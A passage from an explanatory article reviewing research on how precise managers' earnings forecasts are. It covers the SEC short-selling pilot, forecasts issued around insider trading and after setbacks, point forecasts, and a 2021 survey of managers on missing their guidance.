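| Pilot companies | 7.44 | 6.56 | −0.88 |
| Control companies | 7.28 | 6.04 | −1.24 |
| Pilot change minus control change | | | +0.36 |

Forecast ranges narrowed in both groups, but pilot companies' ranges ended up about a third of a cent wider than if they had narrowed as much as the control group's.

The gap was larger for bad news alone. The pilot companies' bad-news forecasts widened by 1.2 to 1.4 cents on a $40 share relative to the control group, depending on how Li and Zhang classified the news. They describe the smaller figure as a 17% drop in precision. These estimates control for fixed differences between companies and between quarters, and for company size, share price volatility, the time left in the quarter and several other factors. The estimates for good news showed slightly narrower forecasts, but were not statistically significant.

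The contrast matters because the theory predicts an effect only for bad news. But a significant result and an insignificant one may not differ significantly from each other. If the two estimates are treated as independent, they differ by about 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

Several other findings fit the idea that managers were protecting the share price. Forecast accuracy did not change significantly, so there is no sign that pilot managers knew less than before. The drop in precision was larger at companies that were smaller, had fewer analysts, or had a finance chief whose wealth depended more on the share price. It came mostly in the second year of the pilot, and was larger where other companies in the industry had already become vaguer. Li and Zhang suggest that managers learned from their peers. A placebo test that treated 2002 as the start of the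 pilot showed no such drop.

They also found that share prices' sensitivity to bad-news forecasts increased significantly more for pilot companies than for control companies. But the headline estimate is for companies that ranked lowest both in size and in market value relative to accounting value. For a pilot company in the middle of both rankings, the same regression implies almost no increase, assuming the ranks run from 0 to 1 as they do elsewhere in the paper. This step in the argument is therefore convincing only for a minority of companies.

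Li and Zhang found a matching result in annual reports. They measured readability with the Gunning fog index, which rises with syllables per word and words per sentence. Among companies less profitable than their industry's median, pilot companies' reports became 3.2% harder to read relative to control companies' reports. Reports by more profitable companies did not change significantly. The 3.2% increase is surprisingly large, since earlier research found a difference of only 0.9% between loss-making and profitable companies. The result was also weaker when Li and Zhang defined bad news in other ways, and they call this part of their work exploratory.

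### More forecasts, and sooner

Managers can also respond to short sellers by changing whether and when they forecast. Clinch, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Short Selling and Firms' Disclosure of Bad News* (a different Li and Zhang), expected pilot companies to disclose more. If short sellers are going to push the price down anyway, a manager gains less by withholding bad news. She also finds it harder to claim later that she had none, which makes a lawsuit more likely.

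Pilot companies became about 5% more likely to issue a bad-news forecast in a given quarter, and issued these forecasts about two days earlier. The evidence on timing is weak, significant only at the 10% level. The increase in forecasts came mainly from moderately bad news, from industries where lawsuits are common, and from companies that already forecast often.

Li and Zhang had found no significant change in how often companies forecast bad news, although their estimate was also positive. Clinch and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to one control variable, which records whether the company issued a forecast in the previous quarter. Without it, the increase they found is no longer significant. The control makes sense before the pilot, because companies tend to keep their forecasting habits, but it is harder to justify during the pilot, when the previous quarter's forecast may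 itself have been a response to short sellers.

Managers can issue forecasts more often and also make them vaguer, because whether to forecast and how precisely are separate decisions. Suppose a manager expects quarterly EPS of $0.47 when the consensus is $0.50. She might once have said nothing and hoped for a strong final month. With short sellers active, she decides that silence is too risky, but she gives a range of $0.44 to $0.50 so that meeting the consensus still seems possible. Investors learn sooner that earnings may fall short, but they can't tell by how much.

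Average precision could also fall without any manager becoming more evasive. Say a company usually issues four bad-news forecasts, each with a five-cent range. The pilot prompts it to issue a fifth, about a smaller and less certain disappointment, with a ten-cent range. The average width rises from five cents to six, although the original four forecasts haven't changed. Random selection doesn't rule this out, because it balances the companies and not the forecasts they choose to issue. The earlier timing of forecasts explains little of the drop in precision. By Li and Zhang's estimates, two extra days would account for only about 4% of it.

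Pilot companies may also have changed how they forecast good news. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Short Sellers and Long-Run Management Forecasts*, found that these companies issued more long-run forecasts of good news, while the frequency of their long-run bad-news forecasts did not change. They think managers wanted to discourage short sellers, who lose money when good news raises the price. The increase was greater at companies with better-quality forecasts, which is evidence against it being empty optimism. The same researchers also found, in *Short sellers and corporate disclosure*, that pilot companies more often released bad-news forecasts alongside good earnings results. But neither Li and Zhang nor Clinch and colleagues found an increase in good-news forecasts for the current quarter, so the evidence that companies became more forthcoming is inconsistent.

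### How much of the precision result survives

The most direct challenge to Li and Zhang's finding is in a footnote by Clinch and colleagues, who found no significant difference in precision between pilot and control companies in their own sample. They had treated the nine months between the SEC's announcement and the start of the pilot as a separate period. When they counted those months as part of the "before" period, as Li and Zhang had done, the drop in precision reappeared.

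The theory predicts the opposite. Clinch and colleagues separated those months because earlier research suggested that short selling had already increased by then. If so, pilot companies should already have been growing vaguer, and removing those months from the baseline should have made the later drop in precision look bigger. Pilot companies may have been unusually precise during the wait, or the shorter baseline may just have made the estimate noisier. Either way, the result depends on whether the baseline includes those months, and reasonable researchers differ on that choice.

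The end of the pilot provided another test, because control companies lost the protection of the price tests in July 2007 and their bad-news forecasts should then have become as vague as those of the pilot companies. They did become vaguer, but so did the pilot companies' forecasts, by a similar amount, even though the rules had not changed for those companies. The difference between the two groups therefore remained. Li and Zhang point out that the financial crisis was beginning, which may have weakened managers' incentive to prop up the share price. That might explain the result, but the result still doesn't support their theory.

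A broader problem is that many researchers have used the same pilot. At the usual 5% threshold, about one test in twenty will look significant even when there is no effect. In *Reusing Natural Experiments*, Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022) counted 434 outcomes that researchers had tested on the pilot, including workplace safety and how analysts round their forecasts. The original papers reported 219 of them as significant. Only about ten percent remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

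The correction raises the required t-statistic, which is the size of an estimate divided by its standard error. A single test needs 1.96. For the pilot, the threshold starts at 3.07, because the first study tested 28 outcomes, and rises to 3.86 by the 434th outcome. Li and Zhang's two estimates for bad news have t-statistics of 2.37 and 2.06, which are above the threshold for a single test but well below the corrected one.

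This may be too harsh on them. They tested a specific prediction, and earlier studies had already linked bad news with vagueness, so their result was more plausible from the start than an effect on workplace safety. Heath and colleagues themselves weigh statistical significance alongside the proposed mechanism and the quality of the research design.

Black and colleagues' most serious doubts, however, concern the mechanism. They found that the pilot had no detectable effect on short interest (the number of shares that short sellers have sold and not yet bought back) or on share returns. (A fall in pilot companies' share prices is therefore unlikely to have distorted Li and Zhang's measure of precision.) By 2005 the uptick rule delayed short sales by minutes at most, which would hardly have mattered to an investor betting on a company's long-term decline, and some trading venues did not apply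 the price tests at all.

Managers might still have feared short sellers and acted on that fear. Clinch and colleagues cite a New York Stock Exchange survey in which 85% of top executives wanted the price tests back. But the survey dates from 2008, after the pilot had ended and during a financial crisis. The SEC received 23 comments from organisations on the original proposal, 20 of them favourable, and Black and colleagues found no letter from a company's managers opposing it. They also found hardly any press coverage.

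Black and colleagues then re-examined four prominent studies of the pilot, on earnings management, investment, audit fees and chief executives' incentives. Li and Zhang's study was not one of the four. Using a larger sample and a simple, consistent method, they found that none of the main results was significant. In a follow-up, *The Road to False Positives* (2025), Black, Desai and colleagues re-examined ten of the more than 80 studies that had reported indirect effects, and again could not reproduce any of the results. These failures lower confidence in any single finding from the pilot, even one with a sensible theory behind it.

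The precision result is therefore suggestive at best. It points in the predicted direction and is strongest at the companies where one would expect it, but it is too fragile to establish that managers make bad news vaguer when the penalty for it rises. A clean null result would not have shown that they don't. If the price tests barely constrained short sellers, the pilot barely raised the penalty, and it offers little evidence of how managers behave when the penalty is severe.

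## Precise forecasts issued to persuade

If a vague forecast softens the market's response to bad news, a precise one should strengthen its response to good news, and managers can use that too. Researchers have found that managers issue narrower forecasts of good news before selling their own shares. They also issue narrower forecasts in general after a setback has damaged their standing, though this effect seems to be small. Point forecasts, the most precise kind, are also a poor sign that a manager knows what the company will earn.

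### Why precision moves prices

Investors combine a company's forecast with what they already believed, and they give it more weight if they expect it to be accurate. Suppose they expect EPS of $2.00, with a standard deviation of ten cents, and the company then forecasts something else. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve and are independent, the weight on the company's figure is:

weight = σ₁² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂²)

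Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the investors' own estimate and σ₂ is that of the company's forecast. The forecast gets a weight of 80% if σ₂ is five cents and 20% if σ₂ is twenty cents. The table shows what investors expect after hearing the forecast.

| Company's forecast | Standard deviation of 5 cents | Standard deviation of 20 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $2.10 (good news) | $2.08 | $2.02 |
| $1.90 (bad news) | $1.92 | $1.98 |

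Precision raises expected EPS by six cents when the news is good and lowers it by six cents when the news is bad. For a $40 share that trades at twenty times expected earnings, six cents of EPS is worth $1.20, or 3% of the price. Vaeth (2026), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, proves that less precise information moves beliefs less for a broad family of symmetric, single-peaked distributions, so the result does not depend on the bell curve.

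Early evidence that investors behave this way comes from 868 forecasts issued between 1983 and 1986. A surprise of a given size moved the share price further when the forecast was more precise. In a sample of 221 point and range forecasts, analysts tended to disagree more afterwards if the company's range was wider than the spread of their own estimates.

Hughes and Pae (2004), in *Voluntary disclosure of precision information*, modeled a manager who can choose whether to tell investors how precise her estimate is. She discloses high precision when the estimate is above what investors expected, and low precision when it is below. Both disclosures support the share price. In the example, a manager forecasting $2.10 would want investors to know that her standard deviation was only five cents, while a manager forecasting $1.90 would prefer not to disclose it.

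Investors can draw conclusions from a manager's silence about precision. If every manager with precise good news says it is precise, then good news without that assurance is probably imprecise, and investors can discount it. The strategy therefore works best when investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or doesn't know how precise her estimate is.

Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2008), in *Voluntary disclosures and information production by analysts*, predict nearly the opposite. In their model, analysts scrutinise the manager's disclosures, and she releases bad news only if it is precise enough, but good news even when it is less accurate. If this were the main influence on real forecasts, published bad news would be more precise than published good news. In the forecasts from 1995 to 2004, good news was more precise, which fits Hughes and Pae better.

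### Before managers trade their own shares

A manager has most to gain from moving the share price when she is about to trade. *Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision* (Cheng, Luo and Yue, 2013) compared forecasts issued before insiders, such as executives and directors, bought or sold their company's shares with forecasts that no such trading followed. Insiders may legally trade if they are not withholding important information. An insider who plans to sell wants a high price, so she would like good news to have a large effect and bad news a small one, while one who plans to buy wants the reverse.

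Cheng and colleagues studied 10,799 earnings forecasts from 1999 to 2006. They measured precision by the width of the forecast range, counting a point forecast as zero width, and controlled for factors including the manager's uncertainty, the precision of her past forecasts, share issues and Regulation FD. Good-news forecasts are usually narrower than bad-news ones anyway, so they tested whether this gap changed before insiders traded. As predicted, it grew before insiders sold and shrank before they bought. When they examined good and bad news separately, before sales and before purchases, all four differences from other forecasts were in the predicted direction.

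| News in the forecast | Before insiders sell | Before insiders buy |
|---|---|---|
| Good | More precise | Less precise |
| Bad | Less precise | More precise |

This is better evidence of motive than the general link between bad news and vagueness. Bad news may make a company harder to forecast, but that does not obviously explain why bad-news forecasts are less precise when managers are about to sell and more precise when they are about to buy. Cheng and colleagues also report that reverse causation, in which the forecast's precision prompts the trading, does not explain their results.

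Extra precision is riskier for the manager than extra vagueness. If her forecast errors have a standard deviation of five cents, the result falls outside a ten-cent range about 32% of the time and outside a four-cent range about 69% of the time. A manager who narrows her range and then trades may have to explain why she profited from a forecast that proved wrong. Cheng and colleagues expected this risk to restrain managers, and they found that trading affected precision less when managers wanted investors to notice the news and so had reason to be more precise (good news before sales and bad news before purchases) than when they had reason to be vague.

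The effect was also weaker at companies where institutions, such as pension funds and mutual funds, owned more of the shares. Institutions monitor managers more closely than individual shareholders do and demand clearer disclosure. The effect was stronger where investors found it harder to judge the quality of the managers' information, as one would expect if the tactic depends on investors failing to recognize it.

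Some of the pattern may have a more innocent cause. *The timing of insider trading and management forecast credibility* reports that fear of lawsuits leads executives to issue more accurate and more conservative forecasts before they sell. A manager who plans to sell may wait to forecast good news until she is sure enough of it to give a narrow range. The paper also found that companies whose insiders did more of their selling shortly after a forecast had more credible forecasts later. Fear of lawsuits explains the vague bad news less well, since shareholders might sue a manager who blurs bad news just before selling.

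### After a setback

Managers may also issue precise forecasts to repair a damaged reputation. Hayward and Fitza (2017), in *Pseudo-Precision?*, argue that a manager who has just missed a forecast will narrow the next one, even though a wider range would be easier to hit, because a precise figure makes her look in control. They draw on psychology experiments in which people took precision as a sign of knowledge. Negotiators who made precise offers, for example, seemed better informed. Hayward and Fitza also cite an experiment in which buyers perceived a price of $395,425 as smaller than $395,000.

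Hayward and Fitza used the last annual EPS forecast that each company issued at least 30 days before its year-end, from 2005 to 2011. This gave them 4,728 forecasts, with an average range of 8 cents. They related the width of the range to three kinds of setback, controlling for the forecast's midpoint, the time to year-end, company size and risk, and many other factors.

| Setback | Coefficient | Narrowing reported | Narrowing implied by the raw correlation |
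|---|---|---|---|
| Company missed its guidance the year before | 0.30 | 2.9 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Share return was below the industry average in the previous quarter | 0.20 | 1.9 cents | 0.8 cents |
| Share price reacted badly to a merger or acquisition announced in the previous quarter | 0.42 | 4.0 cents | 1.0 cent |

All three coefficients are statistically significant, but the reported effects are probably much too large. Hayward and Fitza interpret the coefficients as standard deviations of precision, each worth about 9 cents. The same regression has a coefficient of −3.29 for the midpoint of the forecast. Under their interpretation, a midpoint one standard deviation higher would go with a range 30 cents wider, which is hard to believe when the average range is 8 cents and the two variables have a correlation of only −0.31. If the coefficients are instead in cents, the range would be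 only about 3 cents wider, close to the 2.8 cents that the correlation implies. A setback would then narrow the range by between 0.2 cents and 1 cent.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. After a miss or a badly received merger, managers narrowed their forecasts significantly more when they were predicting higher earnings, which is when investors would be hardest to persuade. There was no such difference after returns below the industry average.

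Habit could explain part of the link with past misses. A company that always gives narrow ranges will miss more of them, so past misses and present precision would be correlated even if nobody was trying to impress investors. Hayward and Fitza controlled for the previous year's precision and found similar results when they allowed for fixed differences between companies. Habit also would not explain why managers became more precise after an unpopular merger. Overconfidence seems an unlikely cause, since a setback should make managers less sure of themselves.

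Hayward and Fitza did not test whether forecasts issued after setbacks were less accurate than others, so they did not show that the extra precision was false. Across their sample, companies with larger forecast errors gave wider ranges, which means the narrow ranges reflected at least some knowledge.

They did examine whether more precise forecasts were associated with higher share returns. Over the three days around a forecast, returns adjusted for market movements were about 0.06 percentage points higher for each cent by which the forecast range was narrower. By this estimate, a company that replaced an average range with a single figure would gain 0.48%, or roughly $9 million at the sample's average market value of $1.9 billion.

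The estimate was positive for forecasts of both higher and lower earnings, although in each group alone it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Under the weighting formula, precise bad news should instead lower the price further. Hayward and Fitza conclude that precision improves investors' general opinion of the managers, whatever the forecast. Traders may also have sound reasons to care about precision. In the theoretical model of *Voluntary Precision Disclosure and Endogenous Market Feedback*, high precision indicates that managers are confident and will invest more.

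A simpler explanation is that the regression did not fully separate good news from bad. Hayward and Fitza compared each forecast with the company's own earlier figures, not with the analyst consensus. If a company earned $1.80 last year and forecasts $2.00 when analysts expect $2.10, its forecast counts as an increase but disappoints the market. Choi and colleagues found that forecasts above the consensus were more often single figures, so precise forecasts probably contained better news on average. Some of the 0.48% may therefore be the market's response to the news itself.

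### Point forecasts that say little

The 0.48% figure also depends on the assumption that each cent of narrowing has the same effect, whether it turns a narrow range into a point or a wide range into a narrow one. *The Superficial Precision of Point Forecasts*, a working paper by Asay, Hribar and Quinto (2023), gives reasons to doubt this. It compares how often companies gave point forecasts with how much analysts disagreed about the companies' earnings, a common measure of uncertainty. Point forecasts were common when analysts largely agreed, less common when they disagreed moderately, and common again when they disagreed widely.

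An honest manager facing that much uncertainty would probably give a wide range or no number. Some managers who gave a point forecast may have hoped to reassure investors, but others may have published the one figure in their budget, so the pattern alone does not establish a motive.

Asay and colleagues also gave a group of sophisticated investors a hypothetical earnings announcement with a range forecast and a point forecast. The investors overwhelmingly considered the range more informative and more credible. Consistent with this, share prices moved less in response to point forecasts than to range forecasts.

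This seems to contradict the evidence from the 1980s, but the comparisons were different. Most forecasts then were ranges, minimums, maximums or general statements, and almost any specific figure is informative compared with "earnings will be better". Cheng and colleagues still found that precise forecasts moved prices more than vague ones, but they left out forecasts in words, and more than 80% of the numerical forecasts in their source were ranges, so they were mostly comparing narrow ranges with wide ones. Investors may respond more to a range as it narrows, but less when it becomes a single figure.

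If so, the standard measures of precision are flawed at the top of the scale, because they give the highest score both to a manager who is certain that earnings will be $2.00 and to one who has no idea but forecasts $2.00.

Forecasts of capital spending, such as spending on buildings and equipment, help researchers study whether managers issue precise forecasts to persuade. Companies give these forecasts as single figures about as often as ranges, which makes the two easier to compare. Spending more or less than forecast is also neither good nor bad in itself, so managers have less reason to set a target they can beat.

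Davidson, Du Pon and Ramasubramanian, in *Don’t Get to the Point. Overprecision in Management Capital Expenditure Forecasts*, studied companies' capital expenditure forecasts from 2003 to 2021. Among companies that gave ranges, narrower ranges were more accurate, measured by the distance from the midpoint to the actual figure. But predicted accuracy dropped by 42% when the range shrank to a single figure. Companies with narrow ranges also revised their forecasts more often than those with wide ranges, but companies that gave a single figure revised them much less.

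Davidson and colleagues suggest that a forecast's format reflects how the company plans. Companies that work through several scenarios end up with a range, which better analysis then narrows. If a company makes only one calculation, it gets a single number, however uncertain, and its managers may also be slower to notice that the forecast has gone wrong.

Point forecasters also had weaker operating cash flow later, but forecast accuracy explained only 4.9% of that link. Giving a point forecast may therefore reflect a different kind of company or management more than it causes poor results. A point forecast can also be reasonable when spending is already committed. One company told the researchers that most of its capital spending came from contracts, such as aircraft orders, that it had signed well before it finished the year's plan.

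### What a track record adds

An outsider can infer very little from a point forecast alone about how much the manager knows, because companies issue them both when earnings are easy to predict and when they are hard to predict. A narrow range is somewhat better evidence, because narrower ranges have generally had smaller errors. It is weaker evidence if the managers are about to sell shares and the news is good, or if they have recently disappointed investors and are promising an improvement.

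People may also judge a precise forecast differently once they know the result. The experiments that Hayward and Fitza cite mostly concern the impression a precise figure makes before anyone can check it. In the experiments reported in *Disconfirming Expectations* (2019), consumers trusted the source of a wrong estimate more if the estimate had been imprecise. Investors may judge differently. If they react the same way, though, a manager who gives a precise figure gains authority at first but loses more trust if she is wrong.

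Companies rarely say how confident they are in a range, so past results help in interpreting it. A manager who forecasts "EPS between $1.95 and $2.05" could be 90% sure or 50% sure. Suppose the result fell outside the range, above or below, in three of the last eight quarters. Three or more misses would happen only about 4% of the time if each range had a 90% chance of containing the result, but about 86% of the time if each had a 50% chance. This record therefore casts serious doubt on a claim of 90% confidence, though eight results are too few to establish the true figure.

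Investors seem to consider a manager's past accuracy. A 2010 draft of a study by Cheng and colleagues cites research by Hutton and Stocken, who found that share prices respond more to a manager's forecast if her earlier ones were accurate. It also cites a 1999 study by Hirst and colleagues, which found that the form of a forecast matters more when the manager has been accurate before. Investors may ignore precision from managers they have no reason to believe, which might explain why a 1993 study found that the form of a forecast made no difference to share returns, in conflict with the other evidence from the 1980s.

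Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Management Forecast Consistency*, found that managers whose errors were consistent had more influence on investors and analysts, even after controlling for accuracy. Investors can correct forecasts that are always five cents too low by adding five cents, but they can't correct forecasts that are two cents off in an unpredictable direction, even though those are more accurate. Consistency mattered more than accuracy in their data, and sophisticated investors and experienced analysts understood its value best.

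Investors who have watched a company report earnings at the top of its forecast range quarter after quarter can learn to expect the top, which limits how much a manager can gain from cautious targets. But with annual forecasts, eight results take eight years to collect, and by then the company may have different managers or a different business.

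## What 357 managers said in 2021 about missing their own guidance

In the 2021 survey by Call and colleagues, most managers who forecast earnings said a miss would damage their credibility, and few thought shareholders would sue over it. This complicates the view that managers are vague because they fear lawsuits. Many also said they protect themselves by publishing a range they expect to beat, which involves no vagueness.

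### The survey and its limits

Call and colleagues emailed 3,643 people at companies listed on US exchanges, and 357 (9.8%) responded. The emails went to the contact named in each company's earnings release, so most respondents who gave their job were investor relations officers (64%), who deal with shareholders and analysts for the company, or finance chiefs (23%). Nine respondents also gave interviews. Responding companies were larger than the others (average market value $1.8 billion, against $1.0 billion), more profitable and more likely to give guidance.

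Most questions used a scale from 0 to 6. Below, "very likely" and "very concerned" mean an answer of 5 or 6, and "not at all" means 0 or 1.

Only managers whose companies forecast EPS saw the questions about missing guidance, and about 123 of the 357 managers answered them. A result near 50% therefore has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. For a similar result among the 59 managers whose companies gave no guidance, the margin is about 13 points.

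Call and colleagues acknowledge that managers may have given answers that flattered themselves or their companies. The managers were also not anonymous to the researchers, who could match each response to the company's financial records. The researchers report no questions about why managers chose a range over a point or how they decided its width. The answers therefore show which penalties managers have in mind when they forecast, but not whether those penalties make their guidance less precise.

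### What managers expect after a miss

Call and colleagues asked what would follow if the company reported earnings below the lower bound of its latest range.

| Consequence | Very likely | Not at all likely |
|---|---|---|
| Later earnings guidance loses credibility | 70% | 3% |
| Analysts scrutinise the company more | 59% | 1% |
| Share price falls significantly | 56% | 3% |
| Board scrutinises management more | 41% | 11% |
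| Hedge funds apply more pressure | 37% | 16% |
| Mutual funds apply more pressure | 24% | 23% |
| Activist shareholders target the company | 11% | 37% |
| Shareholders sue | 10% | 46% |
| Analysts stop covering the company | 5% | 66% |
| Shares become harder to trade | 2% | 52% |

Managers also cared more about meeting their own forecast than any other benchmark. Meeting the latest guidance was very important to 79% of them, compared with 62% for the analyst consensus and 59% for earnings in the same quarter a year earlier. Call and colleagues point out that managers may have answered this way because the questionnaire was about guidance. In the interviews, though, managers gave specific reasons for wanting to meet it. One said that meeting guidance "is all about credibility and delivering on your promise to the markets". Others thought a miss would suggest that they didn't fully understand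 their own business.

Losing credibility hurts a company because investors give its next forecast less weight. In the earlier example, investors gave a precise forecast a weight of 80%, so a forecast ten cents above their own estimate raised that estimate by eight cents. If a bad miss convinces them that the company's forecasts are no more reliable than their own, the weight drops to 50% and the same forecast raises their estimate by only five cents.

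Hutton and Stocken's finding about past accuracy supports the managers on this point, as does a 1996 study by Williams, which Hilary and colleagues cite as evidence that more accurate forecasters have more influence on share prices and analysts' opinions. But these studies compare managers with better and worse records, so they do not measure the damage from a single miss. Managers who forecast several measures worried a little less about their credibility, though the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They may worry less because investors can see which part of the forecast went wrong.

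### Why so few managers mentioned lawsuits

Choi and colleagues built their hypotheses about vague forecasts mainly on the threat of lawsuits. But only 9% of the managers who give guidance were very concerned that it would expose their company to shareholder suits, and 36% were not concerned at all. Even at companies with high litigation risk by a standard measure, only 11% were very concerned.

Managers of companies that give no guidance answered very differently.

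| Possible consequence of guidance | Guiding companies, very concerned | Non-guiding companies, very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Investors focus too much on short-term results | 41% | 64% |
| Results fall short of guidance | 41% | 59% |
| Shareholders are more likely to sue | 9% | 47% |
| Answering questions about guidance takes up resources | 6% | 32% |
| Competitors learn something useful | 13% | 24% |

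One explanation is selection. If the companies that most fear lawsuits give no guidance, a study of published forecasts will mainly include the companies that fear them least. Legal risk could then strongly affect whether managers forecast but have little effect on how precise their forecasts are.

But the two groups differ in other ways. About half of the non-guiding respondents worked in financial companies, and half were finance chiefs, compared with roughly 17% of the guiding respondents. Finance chiefs may worry more about legal liability than investor relations officers do, whatever their company's policy. The non-guiding managers were also more worried about every consequence on the list, as one would expect if some were justifying their company's existing decision not to give guidance.

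The low figure for guiding companies does not rule out a legal motive either. Managers who already attach warnings to their forecasts and leave themselves room for error may see little remaining risk because those precautions work. The question about misses was also about how likely a lawsuit was, not how much damage it would do. A 5% chance of a $20 million loss has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 million, but a cautious manager would fear the 5% chance more. Call and colleagues add that managers who have never faced a suit may underestimate the danger.

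Some archival evidence still links legal risk to how managers set their ranges. In *Implied Confidence in Management Range Forecasts*, Hribar, Huseman and Melessa estimated how confident managers must have been that the result would land inside the range. Managers facing a higher risk of litigation issued ranges that implied more confidence, as one would expect if they wanted more protection against being wrong. Rogers and Van Buskirk found in 2009 that companies cut back their voluntary disclosures after lawsuits over disclosure.

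The survey therefore weakens the usual explanation for the correlation between bad news and vague forecasts, which is fear of lawsuits, but leaves the correlation itself intact. A manager who fears for her credibility has the same reason to make a disappointing forecast vague as one who fears a lawsuit. Reputation is probably the more constant pressure, because the safe harbour makes it hard to win a suit over a forecast that carried proper warnings, while analysts and investors can lower their opinion of a manager on the day the results come out.

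### The risk to the chief executive

A miss can also affect the manager personally. In *Management Forecast Accuracy and CEO Turnover* (2012), Lee, Matsunaga and Park found that chief executives were more likely to leave after inaccurate forecasts, but only when the company was performing poorly, and mainly when the chief executive had a weaker hold on the post. Lee and colleagues conclude that boards treat accuracy as a sign of a chief executive's ability to anticipate events and respond to them.

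The link held whether earnings came in above or below the forecast. Forecasting low may therefore not protect a manager, since a board might also hold a large positive surprise against her. However, the evidence is observational and comes from struggling companies. A company in turmoil is harder to forecast and may also be quicker to replace its chief executive.

Farrell and Whidbee (2003), in *Impact of firm performance expectations on CEO turnover and replacement decisions*, found that boards respond more to the gap between actual and expected performance than to performance alone. The gap mattered more when analysts agreed with each other or when many of them followed the company. Vague guidance might therefore protect a chief executive by keeping analysts from agreeing on what to expect, although neither study tested this.

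Several of the managers whom Call and colleagues interviewed said that some other employees' pay also depended on performance relative to guidance, and that an unrealistic target would be unfair to those employees. This gives managers another reason to publish a number the company can reach.

### Lowering the range instead of widening it

One interviewee described a way to beat guidance without making the forecast vague. If the internal budget were about $3 a share, the manager would forecast $2.90 and raise the figure a little each quarter. Ideally, the guidance would reach $2.97 by the final quarter, and the company would then beat it by three cents.

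The same method works with ranges. For example, a manager might expect EPS of $2.00 and have forecast errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten cents.

| Range | Width | Result below (a miss) | Result inside | Result above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.95 to $2.05 | 10 cents | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| $1.90 to $2.00 | 10 cents | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| $1.85 to $1.95 | 10 cents | 7% | 24% | 69% |
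| $1.90 to $2.10 | 20 cents | 16% | 68% | 16% |

Moving the range down by five cents halves the risk of a miss, from 31% to 16%. To cut the risk as much while keeping the range centred on $2.00, she would have to double its width. Only the wider range would count as less precise. With the lower range, her hit rate would fall slightly, from 38% to 34%, even though she would miss half as often.

A low range can also reduce the share price until the results come out. If investors take the midpoint of $1.90 to $2.00 as her real expectation, they will expect $1.95, which at twenty times earnings takes $1 off the share price. Transport Topics' *Company Earnings Guidance Is Wrong About 70% of the Time* gives an example from 2023, when the retailer Target beat the top of its first-quarter range by 15 cents a share, then disappointed investors with its comments on future earnings. A manager about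 to sell shares would find a low forecast especially unattractive.

Most surveyed managers nevertheless seem to prefer low ranges. Call and colleagues asked 120 of them where the company's internal projection was likely to fall relative to its public range.

| Position of the internal projection | Very likely |
|---|---|
| Above the upper bound | 24% |
| In the upper half | 36% |
| At the midpoint | 29% |
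| In the lower half | 3% |
| Below the lower bound | 3% |

Call and colleagues add the first two rows to report that 60% of managers expect earnings above the midpoint. Managers rated each position separately, so the total may count a few of them twice, but the contrast with the lower half of the range is too large for that to matter. The most common reason for a conservative forecast was to leave room for an unexpected downturn, which 46% of managers said completely explained their conservatism. For 25%, wanting analysts to publish forecasts the company could beat was a complete explanation. No manager said that discouraging competitors completely explained it. The most common reason for an optimistic forecast was to convey confidence, which fits the evidence on forecasts made to persuade.

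### Where the results landed

Reported earnings are consistent with what the managers said. Ciconte and colleagues inferred from 30,106 quarterly range forecasts that managers expect earnings near the top of their ranges. The results changed markedly between the two halves of their sample.

| Period | Result below the range | Result inside | Result above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2001 | 15.4% | 63.2% | 21.5% |
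| 2002–2010 | 13.1% | 41.2% | 45.7% |

The hit rate fell by 22 percentage points entirely because more results came in above the range, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that managers got worse at forecasting. Results below the range became slightly rarer. By 2010, companies reported earnings above their range 60.4% of the time and below it 5.1% of the time. The recovery from the financial crisis probably skewed the 2010 figures, since managers may have expected a worse economy than they got.

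Ciconte and colleagues also looked at quarters from 2002 to 2010 in which a company issued more than one range. Results fell below the first range 31.6% of the time but below the last only 6.5% of the time, even though the average range narrowed from 4.4 cents to 3.5 cents between the two. Part of the improvement must come from managers knowing more as the quarter went on, and companies often issue a second forecast because the first has gone wrong. But better information should also have reduced the share of results above the range, which barely moved, from 42.4% to 40.8%. Managers could have met some of the last forecasts by adjusting the accounts, but that wouldn't explain why so many results exceeded the upper bound.

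Companies beat the top of their range more often when managers had more to gain from it. In the later period, fast-growing companies, whose shares tend to fall sharply after a disappointment, did so 51.5% of the time, compared with 39.4% for slow-growing ones. Large companies did so more often than small ones.

In the later period, analysts' new forecasts corrected only about 9% of the gap between the midpoint of a company's range and the eventual result. When the whole range was below the existing consensus, the company had a 19% chance of meeting that consensus but a 72% chance of meeting the lower one that analysts adopted afterwards. Ciconte and colleagues suggest that analysts may have gone along with managers to keep access to them.

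Investors were less easily misled, as share prices moved as if investors took the top of the range, not the midpoint, as the manager's expectation. The difference was modest, with the top of the range explaining 13.4% of the variation in returns and the midpoint 12.3%. A low range can be worthwhile even when investors recognize that it is low, because analysts still lower the consensus forecast and investors reward companies for beating it.

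These counts of misses also depend on which earnings figure one uses. For 15,927 of the ranges, the company's adjusted earnings differed from its earnings under standard accounting rules. Adjusted earnings fell below the range in 13.8% of these cases, and standard earnings in 58.5%. Adjusted earnings are usually the fair comparison, because most of these forecasts were for adjusted earnings. Even so, whether a company missed its range can depend heavily on which costs it left out.

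### Overconfidence or caution

Managers were far more confident in their ranges than their records seem to justify. When Call and colleagues asked 126 of them how likely earnings were to fall within the initial guidance range, the average answer was 78.5%. In the I/B/E/S data, these managers' companies had reported earnings inside the initial range only 31.2% of the time (35% for quarterly forecasts and 21% for annual ones).

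The next table covers the 88% of managers who put the chance at 70% or more, and gives their companies' results over the previous four years.

| Stated confidence | Share of managers | Results above | Results inside | Results below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.7% | 56.3% | 31.2% | 12.4% |
| 90% | 31.0% | 58.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| 80% | 32.5% | 55.2% | 28.6% | 16.2% |
| 70% | 11.9% | 43.7% | 40.2% | 16.1% |

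Call and colleagues conclude that managers are miscalibrated, meaning that their stated confidence does not match how often they are right. Hribar, one of the four researchers, told Transport Topics that managers "way overestimated" their accuracy. How true that is depends on how the managers understood the question.

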